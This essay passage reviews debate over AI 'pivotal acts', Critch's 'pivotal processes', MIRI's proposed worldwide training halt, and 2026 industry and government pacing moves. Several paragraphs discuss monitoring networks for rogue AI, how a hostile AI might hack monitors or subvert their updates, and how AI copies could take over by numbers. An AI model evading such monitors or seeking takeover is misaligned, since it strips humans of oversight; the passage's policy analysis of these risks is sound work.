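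Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. He denied that the first company to build AGI would have to stop the others itself. Long before building AGI, he argued, the company would probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help regulate AI.

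He also thought that merely planning a pivotal act would do harm. A company planning one would have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world. These employees would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and would distrust each other as the company grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before their rivals could respond. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks.

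Critch wanted humanity to develop ways of disabling a dangerous AI's hardware in an emergency, such as devices that damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he did not want AI companies to develop them.

One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts were already pessimistic about persuading institutions like the United Nations, and that "Humanity should do X" was not a plan. Another saw a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while someone with unlimited political power would need no technology. Realistic plans need some of each, and the more they have of one, the less they need of the other. On this view, the AI ability needed for protection falls as more governments and companies agree to help.

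Critch returned to the subject twelve days after Yudkowsky's list, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed that no AI weak enough to be passively safe could change the world so much by itself. But he saw this as a reason for many states and companies to share the work, in what he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would disable any computers that appeared to be running rogue AI. One country might design the devices and others install them, so no single group would impose the whole system on everyone else.

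Yudkowsky answered that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such plans are scary.

A commenter who worked on hardware and software systems thought people were exaggerating how easily an AI could hack a system that monitors the internet for rogue AIs. Many separate computers could inspect internet traffic and send alerts, in a fixed format, to a supervising computer that outsiders could not contact directly. People would review each alert before anyone acted on it. The commenter admitted that even if the system was never hacked, it might fail to recognise a rogue AI.

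Another participant in the discussion explained why recognizing a rogue AI would be so hard. An imprecise detector would either shut down harmless computers or miss dangerous ones. A precise detector that never changed would have to remain correct as AI improved. Regular updates would solve that problem, but would give a hostile AI more opportunities to attack the people and software supplying them. A large population of trusted AIs could help review alerts and check updates, but it could not determine what a rogue AI looks like.

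### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, whose arguments for MIRI's position came up earlier, objected to making it socially unacceptable even to discuss pivotal acts, though he had no objection to pivotal processes. He argued that even if someone thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that humanity would need a pivotal act, it would be unwise to make people less prepared for that case.

Bensinger distinguished two meanings of "safer". A choice can be less likely to cause a disaster, or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, sharing a plan among many institutions might make a mistake by one AI company less likely while giving other companies time to build something worse. Bensinger expected an AI to destroy the world within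 a few years of the first AGI unless someone prevented it, so he gave a lot of weight to the risk of delay.

He also suggested a less destructive act than burning GPUs. A developer could use AGI to make accurate software copies of human brains, then run thousands of copies of the best thinkers at very high speed. The copies could monitor AI projects around the world and intervene only where they found danger. They would be a small population of fast human-level minds, and people might trust them more easily than an AI because they would be copies of people they knew. But someone replied that making the copies would require experiments on human brains, which could take longer than building a dangerous AI.

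A critic in the same discussion put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at perhaps 2 to 5 per cent. In a similar argument under another LessWrong post, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a commenter compared AI safety to that of a nuclear power station, where a heroic act can sometimes prevent a meltdown but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection. Bensinger thought that people could not tell from a general rule about complex systems whether AGI was an exception to it.

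Christiano's objection, in his reply to Yudkowsky's list that June, was closer to the power station comparison. He thought aligned AIs could speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the risks and use opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. No single act would have to be pivotal, and he thought looking for a pivotal act led people to imagine unrealistic futures.

Critch and Christiano gave good reasons to prefer many smaller measures to a secret plan by one company. Bensinger's point about delay is also sound, but on its own it doesn't favour either approach. No one has yet shown that the smaller measures would together be enough, or that a company attempting a pivotal act would be less likely to destroy the world than the rivals it meant to stop.

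### MIRI's turn to a worldwide halt

In point 4 of the list, Yudkowsky had allowed one alternative to a pivotal act, a halt everywhere to progress in computer hardware and software. MIRI later made a version of this its main proposal. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to track every GPU sold and to be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if it broke the ban. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would concentrate on persuading governments to halt development of AI more capable than humans.

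In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement that a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4 and a millionth of the run that Karnofsky assumed. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that made powerful AI possible with less computing power, because better software would otherwise make the limits useless.

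A halt would need no advanced AI, so nobody would have to solve alignment first, but it would need a great deal of political agreement. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist. Yudkowsky's questions to Critch also apply to a halt, because someone would have to monitor computers in countries that might refuse. His mention of airstrikes shows that he thought governments might have to use military force.

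A halt could prevent both kinds of takeover if it came before human-level AI. If it came afterwards, a limit on training would do little to restrict the number of copies, since anyone with a human-level model's files could keep running it, so the rules on chips would matter more. At Epoch AI's central estimate, 16 H100s could run about 230 digital workers, so a hidden group below the chip limit would be far too small to overpower humanity by numbers. A superintelligence might need so little hardware that the same limit would offer much less protection, which is why MIRI wants the halt to begin before anyone can build one.

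### Pacing proposals and the White House accord

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies began to argue publicly for slowing down. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right.

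A company can admit evaluators on its own without weakening its competitive position much, but if it slows down alone, it may lose its lead. Not every developer wanted to slow down. Three days after the essay appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He did point out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

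Slower progress would postpone Yudkowsky's deadline without removing it. That could still help a lot if Shlegeris is right about how much people could do with a few years of human-level AI. Evaluators would also help, since they could tell outsiders what the most advanced systems can do.

On 29 September, Donald Trump signed a voluntary agreement between the US government and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (September 2026). The agreement concerns how companies supervise their own work, whereas MIRI's draft would limit how powerful an AI anyone could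 build. It also does not bind developers that did not sign.

On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026). But Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI, so the appointment is weak evidence that the government intends to slow AI down.

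Talks between the United States and China could matter more, because they have most of the world's AI computing power. On 25 September, the US government announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The agreement gives them a way to exchange the kind of evidence that Critch hoped would persuade governments to act, but it does not commit either country to limit training or track chips.
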